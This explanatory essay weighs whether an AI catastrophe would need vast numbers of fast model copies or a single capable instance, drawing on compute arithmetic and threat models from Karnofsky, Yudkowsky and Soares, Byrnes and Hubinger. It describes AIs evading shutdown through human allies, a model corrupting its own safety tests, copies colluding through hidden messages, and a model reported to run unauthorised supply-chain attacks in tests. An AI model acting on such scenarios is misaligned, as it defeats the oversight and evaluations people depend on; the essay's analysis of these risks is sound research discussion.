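# Whether catastrophic AI would need many fast copies or a single model

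## Models, copies and the computers they run on

Large AI models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and China's DeepSeek are neural networks that a developer trains once, at great expense, and then runs in as many copies as its hardware allows. The same model can hold one conversation or several million at once, and it can work at about a person's pace or many times faster. People who worry that such systems could one day cause a catastrophe disagree about how much the number and speed of copies matter.

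Their dispute depends on two questions. The first is whether a catastrophe would need large numbers of copies working at high speed, or whether a single copy of a capable enough model could cause one. The second is whether the computing power behind it would be large enough for a government or a company to notice, even after models become small and cheap. The second question matters for policy because a warehouse of chips is harder to hide than a computer file.

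Catastrophe here means the death of millions of people or more, or a lasting loss of human control over the world's future. A costly cyberattack or a market crash does not count. An AI might cause a catastrophe by acting on its own, against the wishes of everyone with authority over it, or people might cause one by using an AI as a tool. The AI has less to do when people misuse it, because they supply their own labor, money and computers and need the model only for what they cannot do themselves. An AI acting alone has to obtain those things or do without them. Some cases fall in between, such as when someone gives an AI a harmful task and then loses control of it.

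### One file, many instances

Training produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion of them. According to *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, a benchmark from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, they take up about 800 gigabytes in a compact format. They fit on a portable drive, and copying them over a one-gigabit office connection takes about two hours. The copy works exactly as well as the original, whereas a second human expert takes decades to raise and educate. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a book chapter discussed below, lists unlimited duplication among the advantages of digital minds over biological ones.

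Running the model, which is called inference, is what costs money. A model writes one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to work through the parameters again. They can do this quickly only if the parameters are in the chips' fast memory. Nvidia's GB300 has 288 gigabytes of this memory, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs at least three of them to run. It needs ten of the older H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each.

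Each running session of the model is an instance, and an instance that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, is an agent. Instances on the same chips share one set of weights in memory, so a thousand "copies" of a model may involve only one copy of the file. The second instance needs much less hardware than the first because it adds only its own working record of the text it has read and written so far.

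### What a token costs

Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the rule that producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter involved, one for a multiplication and one for an addition.

Many recent models use only a minority of their parameters to process each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, describes a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which parts of the network consist of many small sub-networks, called experts. In the Pro version, each layer of experts has one shared expert that processes every token and 384 others, from which a routing step picks six for each token. About 49 billion parameters, some 3% of the total, are active per token, so processing a token takes about 98 billion FLOP, rather than the 3.2 trillion it would take if all parameters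 were active. The memory the model occupies still depends on its total number of parameters.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. By Erdil's formula, a conventional 70-billion-parameter model (the Llama 3 design, with 80 layers) uses as much computation for attention as for its parameters once the text reaches about 53,000 tokens. Newer designs, including DeepSeek's, reduce this computation by attending to only part of the earlier text.

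### Many slow instances or a few fast ones

To produce a token, a chip first fetches the parameters from memory and then does the arithmetic. The fetching takes equally long whether one instance is waiting for the result or three hundred are, and for this reason operators process many instances together in a batch. In the simplest case that Erdil considers, a model on a single chip with short texts, the time per token is the larger of two quantities:

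time per token = max( *pN/B* , 2*Nb/C* )

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes each one occupies, *B* the bytes the chip can fetch per second, *b* the number of instances in the batch and *C* the chip's FLOP per second. The first quantity is fetching time and the second is arithmetic time, and they are equal when *b* = *pC*/2*B*. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and fetches 3.3 terabytes per second, which for two-byte parameters gives a batch of about 300. Below that number, extra instances add almost no time. On such a chip, one instance of a model with 8 billion parameters would generate about 200 tokens per second, and in principle 300 instances could each run at the same speed, for a total near 62,000 tokens per second. An operator who runs only one instance leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

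Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that a set of chips produces across all instances, and serial speed is the number that a single instance produces. Increasing serial speed can reduce throughput. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) shows a configuration in which raising the speed of each instance from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

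The SemiAnalysis measurements of DeepSeek-V4-Pro show the same thing at the scale of a whole rack. In the most crowded setting, 32 GB300 chips served 4,096 sessions at once, or 128 per chip, each at about 13 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. In the fastest setting, 72 chips served 18 sessions, or one for every four chips, each at 73 tokens per second.

The tradeoff between speed and the number of users served varies a good deal with the model, the chip and the software. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports a less steep tradeoff for an older model on a different Nvidia chip. Going from 30 to 200 tokens per second per user raised the cost of a million tokens from $0.28 to $1.06. Even so, a chip can serve only about one twenty-fifth as many users at the higher speed.

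Serial speed also has a ceiling, whatever the budget. An operator can split a model across more chips so that each has less to fetch, but the chips must then exchange partial results several times in every layer. Past some point, the delay outweighs the gain. In Erdil's simplified model, a 70-billion-parameter network on H100s peaks at 234 tokens per second on 26 chips. The time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Better software and newer chips have since raised the ceiling. Shan and colleagues report up to 500 tokens per second from GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters in total, on one eight-chip server that could handle only one request at a time.

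A model can produce output faster without becoming more capable. Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode* describes a paid option that offers up to 2.5 times the output speed from the same model, with no change in its intelligence. For Claude Opus 5, the option costs $50 per million output tokens, twice the standard rate of $25 given in The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

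### The accounting identity

The computation that a group of AI instances uses follows from three numbers:

**computation per second = number of instances × tokens per second each × FLOP per token**

Multiplying these factors gives the group's total compute demand, which bears on whether anyone would notice. Whether a catastrophe would need many fast copies is a question about the first two factors, the number of copies and their speed.

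A model with 50 billion active parameters, about the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uses 100 billion (10^11) FLOP per token. A thousand instances generating 20 tokens per second each use 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. That is the arithmetic capacity of about three H100s running at 70% of peak, which Erdil treats as a practical limit. If a developer then got the same abilities from a model a tenth of the size, the demand would fall tenfold, provided that users changed nothing else.

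| Active parameters | Instances | Tokens per second each | FLOP per token | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 1,000 | 20 | 10^11 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 5 billion | 1,000 | 20 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 5 billion | 10,000 | 20 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 5 billion | 1,000 | 200 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^15 |

Running ten times as many copies of the small model, or running it ten times as fast, cancels its compute saving. Longer reasoning has the same effect. If the large model solves a problem in 2,000 tokens and the small one needs 20,000, both use 2 × 10^14 FLOP. At 20 tokens per second, the small model takes 17 minutes and the large one takes under two, so a user who wants the small model to solve as many problems per day must run ten times as many instances (the third row of the table). How far longer reasoning and repeated attempts (inference-time search) can make up for a smaller model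 is an empirical question that can't be answered from the identity.

Using the identity to convert FLOP into chips gives a minimum, and real systems need far more. If we count 2 FLOP per active parameter, the crowded GB300 setting described above used about 7% of the arithmetic Nvidia advertises for the chip, and the fast setting used less than 0.1%. The third and fourth rows of the table are therefore equal only in theory, because on most hardware a fast population needs more chips than a slow one with the same total output.

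Models use computation to read tokens as well as to write them, and agents read a great deal. In the recorded coding sessions that Shan and colleagues use for a newer benchmark, the median request contains 140,000 tokens of input. The model has already processed most of this text, and a system that stores its earlier work could avoid repeating up to about 99% of it.

The number of chips or megawatts needed for a given amount of AI work also changes quickly, so a count of instances per chip can go out of date within weeks. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold performance improvement within 26 days of that model's release. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early samples of Nvidia's next system did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 when running DeepSeek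 R1.

### Three ways to exceed human ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three forms that greater-than-human intelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation or individual. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* summarises the third form, a quality superintelligence, as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference in intelligence to the gap between humans and other animals.

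Speed and collective superintelligence correspond closely to two factors in the accounting identity, tokens per second and the number of copies. Quality has no matching factor. A larger model is often better and uses more FLOP per token, but better training can also improve a model without changing that figure. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 essay, applies Bostrom's terms to language models in this way. It argues that one human-level AI may replace one worker and presents "minimal risk", while a million of them, roughly the number the model's training cluster could run, may amount to a collective superintelligence.

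Speed and numbers are imperfect substitutes. A collective helps only with work that can be divided, loses time to communication, and doesn't make any of its members faster. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side finish only a little earlier than one. The summary infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. It considers the objection that a group has more varied knowledge and approaches, and replies that a single fast system could try varied approaches in turn. AI chips, however, are better suited to running many slow instances than one fast one. Slow instances produce the cheapest tokens, and serial speed has a ceiling that doesn't apply to the number of instances.

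Bostrom also held that any of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. They would differ in what they can do directly, but in the long run they would all have the same reach. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture on the dangers of AI, called this an odd conclusion. If Bostrom is right, a catastrophe could begin with one very capable instance that goes on to produce a large population, though it would still have to find the chips to run them on.

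## The view that danger needs a large, fast population of AIs

The best-known argument that AIs could be dangerous through numbers alone is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Bostrom and others had focused on systems far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky agrees that such a system would be dangerous but argues that AIs no smarter than people would be dangerous too, because there could be so many of them.

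### A population to rival humanity's

In the essay, Karnofsky assumes that AIs with human-like research and planning abilities are working together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. He leaves aside why they would turn against people.

The argument starts with the first AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Karnofsky supposes, for concreteness, that it arrives around 2036 as a single trained model. Training it takes far more computation than running it, so the developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number of copies is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

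The population would then grow. The copies might have the skills of highly paid engineers, scientists and financial traders, so they could earn money to rent more hardware. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had. Karnofsky thinks this could push the population into the billions and give it an economy at least as large as the human one. People would then face opponents about as numerous and as skilled as themselves.

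Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way around attempts to switch off its servers. It might recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property in their own names, or keep using a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work.

Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, so no single group could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that if the AIs side with one another, only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans matter. But if the AIs stayed loyal to different owners, they would form rival camps, and their total number would matter much less.

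### Where the number comes from

Karnofsky gets the figure of several hundred million by dividing the compute needed to train the model by the compute needed to run it. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running the model at about human speed takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The compute used for training could therefore run the model for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Both inputs are loose versions of estimates from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on when "transformative AI" (TAI) might become affordable. Cotra puts the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second and a transformative model at about ten times that, to allow for the state of neural-network design in 2020. Karnofsky's figure for running the model is a hundredth of Cotra's. With Cotra's figure, 10^30 FLOP would provide only about 3 million years of running time.

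But Cotra also expects training to take more compute than Karnofsky assumes. In the scenarios Cotra weights most heavily, the median estimates run from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long a stretch of experience the model needs for each data point. Even at the higher estimate of the compute needed to run a model, that would be enough to run one for 30 million to 300 trillion years. Most of that range lies above Karnofsky's figure of "several hundred million", but the range is so wide that the figure can only be an illustration.

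Cotra's report also can't show that danger requires a population, because its definition of a transformative model already includes many copies. The research group Epoch AI explains that Cotra defines such a model as one that would change the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it were running.

### Why training hardware can run so many copies

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (Finnveden, 2023) gives a general explanation for why training a language model takes far more computing power than running one instance of it. A model learns by predicting trillions of tokens of text, while a single instance writes only tens of tokens per second. To get through the training text within months, the developer needs enough hardware to run a huge number of instances at once.

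Suppose that a model has *p* parameters and uses *kp* FLOP to process a token, and that the developer trains it on *m* tokens per parameter, or *mp* tokens in all. Each training token costs about 3*kp* FLOP. The prediction itself takes *kp*, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much. The whole run therefore costs 3*kmp*² FLOP. If it lasts *N* seconds, the same hardware can later process

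tokens per second = (3*kmp*²/*N*) / *kp* = 3*mp*/*N*

In the time it took to train the model, the hardware could generate about three times as many tokens as the training text contained.

The formula also implies that developers can run more copies after larger training runs. Finnveden uses 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model. At a fixed ratio, doubling the parameters also doubles the training text, so training takes four times as much compute but running a copy takes only twice as much. A developer who trains the bigger model in the same time needs four times the hardware, which can then run twice as many copies.

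Finnveden then considers a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of 2023. It would have about 11 trillion parameters, and the hardware could generate 23 million tokens per second, enough to run about 500,000 instances at 50 tokens per second each. That is about 600 times fewer than Karnofsky's 300 million. Part of the difference is in hardware, because a year-long run of 10^30 FLOP would need about eight times all the AI chips in Finnveden's count. The rest is because each of Finnveden's instances uses about 20 times as much computation per second as one of Karnofsky's.

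Finnveden infers from these figures that AI will change the world through large amounts of mediocre or specialised thinking before it surpasses human experts in general. This holds only if having more AIs, or faster ones, can make up for lower ability. If it can't, Finnveden writes, people might go on doing most AI research until AIs became good enough to overtake them by a wide margin.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the 2024 forum essay, gets a similar count from the speed of actual chips. Meta trained its Llama 3 70B model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. Each H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens per second in total when running a model like this, so the cluster could produce 48 million tokens per second, enough for 1.2 million instances at 40 tokens per second each. Llama 3 was far from human-level, and the calculation assumes that a human-level model would have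 the same ratio of training compute to running compute.

The forum essay's instances are much faster than Karnofsky's, which run at human speed. Forty tokens is about 30 words, and Cotra puts average speaking speed at 2.5 words per second. At that speaking speed, Meta's cluster could run about 14 million instances, though people may well think faster than they talk.

Estimates based on FLOP probably overstate how many copies could run. Finnveden assumes that chips use half their arithmetic capacity when they run a model. In SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even the most crowded setting used about 7%, which would reduce Finnveden's 500,000 instances to about 70,000. The developer also has to pay to run the copies after paying for training. That may be a small obstacle, because investors who have seen a human-level model work would probably pay to run it.

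### Amodei's country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a smaller population of much more capable AIs. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". AI systems in 2024 could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds.

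In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei used the image to pose a question for a national security adviser. Suppose a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027 and could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Amodei thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

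The thought experiment gives the AIs quality, numbers and speed at once, so it can't show which of the three the danger depends on. Amodei also says that terrorists could use "some of the people in the new country" to cause much more destruction than they could alone, a danger that might need far fewer AIs.

Amodei also does not expect a hundredfold speed advantage to produce results a hundred times sooner. Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed amount of time, some questions can't be settled without new data, and many projects have to wait for people to make decisions. Amodei predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that these limits will hold AI back heavily at first and that it will gradually find ways around many of them.

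### What copies have that human groups lack

A million copies of a model would need no training, unlike a million new hires, and they could improve together. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* points out that when instances share the same weights, a developer can retrain the model once and update every copy. A commenter on the essay describes a possible setup in which instances doing ordinary jobs send their hardest cases to a central training system, which keeps updating the shared model so that no copy is more than a few hours out of date.

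Other commenters object that identical copies would share blind spots, whereas human groups benefit from their differences. A developer could create some variety by training groups of copies for particular kinds of work, as Amodei suggests, but an improvement to one group might then not help another.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on the copies sharing a goal, and identical weights don't guarantee that. Amodei notes that AI models display different personalities and behaviour in different circumstances. Copies of the same model can also work for competing companies. A common goal is easier to explain when people misuse AI, because whoever controls the copies can give them all the same instructions. If the AIs are acting on their own, they have to arrive at a common goal and find one another without their operators noticing.

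### Whether the argument needs so many

Karnofsky's conclusion may hold without hundreds of millions of copies, and probably no one could put so many to use at once. A manager suddenly given a million new staff would have to find work for them, organise them into teams and stop them undoing one another's work. New products also need factories, trials, regulatory approval and customers, and the first developer might have only a year or two before its rivals caught up. These problems would be smaller in research, because it divides more easily into separate projects, and some copies could manage the others.

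Governments might also provide the safe base that Karnofsky's AIs would otherwise have to secure for themselves. If the United States and China come to see advanced AI as vital to their security, each may build protected sites for it, with independent power supplies and military defences. AIs that later turned on their operators would already have that base, even if there were only a few of them.

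Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run human-level AI on only a tiny share of the available computers. A single AI might break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit human allies and earn money until those allies were running a huge number of AIs. Having few other AIs around could even help, because there would be less competition for server space. Karnofsky's view therefore allows for a start with one AI, but the population still grows large, and its size matters when the AIs try to overpower everyone else.

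The lower estimates raise a different problem. Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs would match a large part of humanity, but a million would not, since about 5 billion people are of working age. A commenter on the forum essay asked why a few million AIs could outcompete 8 billion people. Its author answered that people are poorly organised and busy keeping civilisation running, while the AIs could concentrate on improving themselves. The commenter was not convinced. If AI research is the most valuable thing a million extra minds could do, many more people would presumably be doing it already. With only a million copies, the argument has to rely on speed, coordination or rapid growth, because people would far outnumber the AIs.

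### Fewer copies at launch

The estimates above assume that a human-level model will need about as much computation per task as earlier models did. The philosopher Toby Ord questions this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could do better on hard problems by reasoning for longer. If developers reach human level through longer reasoning that uses 100 times as much computation per task, the hardware that trained the model can run only a hundredth as many tasks at launch.

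| Estimate | Copies | Speed of each | Equivalent number at 100 times the computation per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 300 million | human | 3 million |
| Karnofsky, with Cotra's running cost | 3 million | human | 30,000 |
| Finnveden | 500,000 | 50 tokens per second | 5,000 |
| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* | 1.2 million | 40 tokens per second | 12,000 |

The extra computation would also raise the price of the work. Karnofsky's population grows because its members earn more than they cost to run. Ord thinks the first human-level AIs might cost more than the people they could replace, in which case this growth would not begin straight away. Researchers could then study the systems, and political leaders could see demonstrations of them, before the systems had much effect on the world.

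Kidd, in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), applies the same reasoning to Karnofsky's scenario. At its highest setting, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Kidd finds the scenario "much less plausible" if the first human-level AIs are that expensive. As a result, Kidd became somewhat less worried about large or fast populations of AIs and slightly more worried about systems that are qualitatively smarter than people.

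The shortage might be brief. Kidd estimated that running costs fall about tenfold a year, which would offset a hundredfold increase in two years. Developers can also use an expensive model to train a cheaper one. In a reply to Kidd, the pseudonymous writer Gwern explains that each problem a reasoning model solves can become a training example for its successor, with the dead ends removed, so that the successor reaches the answer with less searching. A developer might keep the expensive versions private and release a model only once it was cheap to run. Outsiders would then see no shortage, and the first human-level AI they encountered could already exist in large numbers.

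Ord takes this possibility seriously and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. During training, the program repeatedly searched through possible moves and then learned to predict what the search would recommend. The finished program was rated 5,185 when it searched and 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it didn't. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. After training, the program could play at a professional level with little computation, but it still needed the computationally intensive search to play at a superhuman level. If language models turn out the same way, a developer could use its hardware to run many human-level instances or far fewer superhuman ones.

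Ord's argument also applies mainly to widespread use, where a developer has to pay for the extra reasoning on each of millions of jobs. Someone with a single question could let the model generate trillions of tokens in search of an answer and still spend little compared with the cost of training it.

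## The view that one instance or a few would be enough

Many people who worry about AI think counting instances is the wrong way to judge the danger. An AI far more capable than any person might not need others like it. A less capable AI could do great harm if people had already trusted it with something important. A group with its own money and staff might need a model only for a skill its members lack.

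### An AI that can't be compared with one worker

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. On the book's website, they address the question *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* Humans need a civilisation to take over the world because one human can do so little alone, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this applies to AI, since one instance could be far more capable than any human. They also don't expect an AI instance ever to be much like an individual person, so they put little weight on comparing the number of instances with the number of people.

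A very capable AI could use the computers, robots and laboratories that people have already built and replace them later with something better, so it would not have to build its own economy before it could act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans began with nothing on the savannah and built an industrial civilisation, whereas a superintelligence would start with ours.

The savannah comparison also supports the other side. Human civilisation took a very large number of people thousands of generations to build. One exceptionally clever person on the savannah would have achieved little. Amodei's point that experiments take a fixed amount of time applies here too, although a better scientist might need fewer of them.

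The argument from quality is hard to test because no such AI exists, and it is partly true by definition, since one instance of a sufficiently capable AI would be enough. People can still disagree about whether such an AI would ever be alone. Training hardware can run so many instances that a superintelligence would be alone only in unusual circumstances. A developer might be testing a new model before releasing it, or each instance might need so much computation, perhaps much of a data centre, that the developer could run only a few.

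### Whether a million instances would follow anyway

Even if an AI needed a million instances to take over the world, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a million would be running soon after the first such AI appeared. With computers, they write, the hard part is getting a machine to do something at all, and speed and volume soon follow. Speech recognition and real-time 3D graphics, for example, needed the most powerful computers for only a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were already running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release.

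In a note to the page, Yudkowsky and Soares say that numbers would turn out to be important only "contrary to our best guess", so this second answer doesn't concede that numbers matter. But anyone who relies on it has accepted much of Karnofsky's view, because the danger then depends on the size of the AI population. Anything that limits that population, such as the supply of chips or the cost of each instance, also limits the danger.

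The answer is strongest for an AI inside a large company, which already has the chips and can start new copies within minutes. Someone who stole the model's weights could copy the file just as easily but would have nowhere to run a million instances, which would take thousands of chips even in the most crowded setting SemiAnalysis measured. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that today's instances don't all work together. If the delay before mass use were a few years, as it was for speech recognition, governments would have some time to respond.

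### A brain in a basement

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a dangerous AI might need very little hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes defends a version of an older scenario in which a small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within months or less. Byrnes predicts that someone will discover a different and far more efficient kind of learning algorithm, and doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent.

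The main evidence for this view is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet the same design has produced farmers, physicists and company founders. There are 8 billion copies of it, and a person can learn industrial design without anyone redesigning the brain. Byrnes thinks one consumer gaming chip could train an algorithm with this ability from scratch and run it at human-level skill and speed. Once the approach showed any promise, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research.

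A human-level AI could plausibly run on one chip. Cotra's estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, is about what a single H100 can do. Byrnes makes a similar comparison in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treating the brain's computation as an upper bound on what such an AI would need. He also notes that Yudkowsky's estimate is lower still and that a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is orders of magnitude higher.

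The claim about training is much bolder. An H100, which is more powerful than a gaming chip, can perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The lowest median training estimate in Cotra's main scenarios is about 300 million times that. Byrnes replies that estimates based on today's methods are irrelevant to a new method. This could be right, but the claim then rests on Byrnes's view of how the brain works, and nobody has yet built a machine that confirms it. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect superintelligence to come from language models instead. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* disputes a related claim in the older scenario, that an AI could go from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's in days or hours.

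If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations could eventually train a superintelligence, and knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only slightly. But even in this scenario, there would soon be many copies of the AI. Byrnes thinks the world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level copies, which makes it more plausible that AIs could survive without people to run the power stations and chip factories.

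### An AI that people already trust

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gives his personal views in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024). He describes a danger from AIs of roughly human ability that companies and governments have come to rely on. The danger doesn't require new hardware, and the AIs wouldn't have to break into important systems because people would already have given them access.

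In one scenario, a fictional AI company uses a model to run its safety research, including tests of the model itself. Training has given the model a goal the company never intended. The model corrupts the tests so that they find nothing wrong, and later models inherit the goal. In the other scenario, the US government uses a model throughout its offices, and copies of the model pass secret information to China.

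Hubinger expects most of the direct risk of an AI takeover to come from later, more intelligent models. The sabotage matters because it might happen while AIs are taking over safety research from people, which would be the last good chance to find the problem. A few instances could therefore make a catastrophe possible, but the successors that carried it out might be very numerous.

Neither scenario works with a single instance. The fictional company has many copies of the model check the same results, and the sabotage fails unless they all behave consistently. The theft of secrets needs a chain of at least four instances in different organisations, each of which has to recognise its part in the plan. Hubinger suggests that the copies could coordinate by sending one another messages, or by each working out independently what the others would do.

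In this scenario, unlike Karnofsky's, the victims start and run the copies for their own purposes and pay for the chips, so the sabotage adds almost nothing to the demand for computing power. High speed isn't necessary either. Hubinger expects a capable saboteur to pass up many opportunities because acting on them would arouse suspicion.

Hubinger also sketches a test of whether a model could do this, a war game set in a simulated company. One instance writes a plan and sends it to the other copies, which must carry it out without consulting one another unless they find a hidden way to communicate. Teams of people would play the same game to check its difficulty, and at least some of the well-prepared teams should be able to win. This implies that the task is small enough for one good team. Hubinger doesn't expect anyone to be able to build the full test soon.

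The argument's weakest point is that people might discover the sabotage. Hubinger thinks an organisation could probably recover from any single act of sabotage if evidence of it emerged. A catastrophe would then require sabotage that stays hidden, possibly through a long series of acts, each of which could be detected. One commenter on the essay expects that an attempt will fail and alert people before any attempt succeeds. Another asks why a company would leave an untrusted model unsupervised when a weaker, trusted model could check its work for anything suspicious.

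There is some evidence that models take harmful actions nobody asked for. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate. As AISI describes it, the finding concerns how often a model misbehaves, but Hubinger's scenarios also require many copies pursuing the same hidden goal.

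### A group that lacks one skill

A group that wanted to misuse AI might have money, equipment and volunteers but no expert, and a single session with a model might be enough to provide the missing expertise. How much this would help depends on whether the group lacks an idea or labour. Past weapons programmes have varied widely in how many people they needed.

Such a group would probably prefer to run a model privately, because AI companies can refuse requests and close accounts. The size of the smallest useful model therefore matters. Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND studied this in *Small models, big threats* (2026), using test results for more than 5,000 publicly available language models.

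Puri averaged each model's scores on six standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. For each date, Puri then took all the models that beat a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. The best model on the list averaged 52%, well above 35%, but Puri found similar trends at higher scores and on each test separately.

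The second half of the study estimates how much hardware a criminal or propagandist would need. Puri modelled four campaigns on real cases:

- an email fraud like the one that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015
- a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages about Brexit
- telephone scams that use a copy of someone's voice
- the production of about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail.

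Puri measured how much computation a V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip, needs to process each kind of text, sound or image. Puri then simulated many runs with different model sizes and amounts of material, and widened the range of estimates tenfold in both directions to allow for factors outside the simulation that could raise or lower the computation needed. Ten V100s, which would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for even the highest estimate.

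An H100 running at full capacity could generate the largest version of the Twitter campaign in roughly ten minutes. That version has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, written by a model with 30 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, this comes to 6 × 10^17 FLOP.

Puri acknowledges that test scores can mislead, because developers may have tuned their models to do well on these tests. The estimates also assume that a model with at most 30 billion parameters is good enough to run each campaign, which nobody has fully shown. And some of the hard work is done before the simulation begins. In the email fraud, for example, the attackers start with access to the company's email accounts.

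More importantly, none of the four campaigns would be a catastrophe. They need a lot of passable writing, speech or images, whereas the argument about a missing expert concerns difficult knowledge. Puri does extend the argument to catastrophes, suggesting that an attacker might need very little computing power to design a deadly pathogen, while the harm from drone swarms or mass surveillance would grow with scale. But the study doesn't measure any such case, and Puri notes that an attacker with a design would still need a laboratory.

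Cybersecurity provides better evidence on expert skill, because testers can see whether a model finishes a job that normally takes a specialist. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models. In 2026 it found a narrower gap, but it cautions that downloadable models may not match the most recent advances. The Decoder reports a gap of about seven months on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the price doesn't show how far the cheaper model got.

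### What a single run can do

In December 2026, AISI published the strongest evidence so far that one run of a model can do highly skilled work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which represents the computer systems of a fictional research company. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weakness planted for the models to find, and they had to get through it without human help.

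| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour, so it can't have used many chips. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

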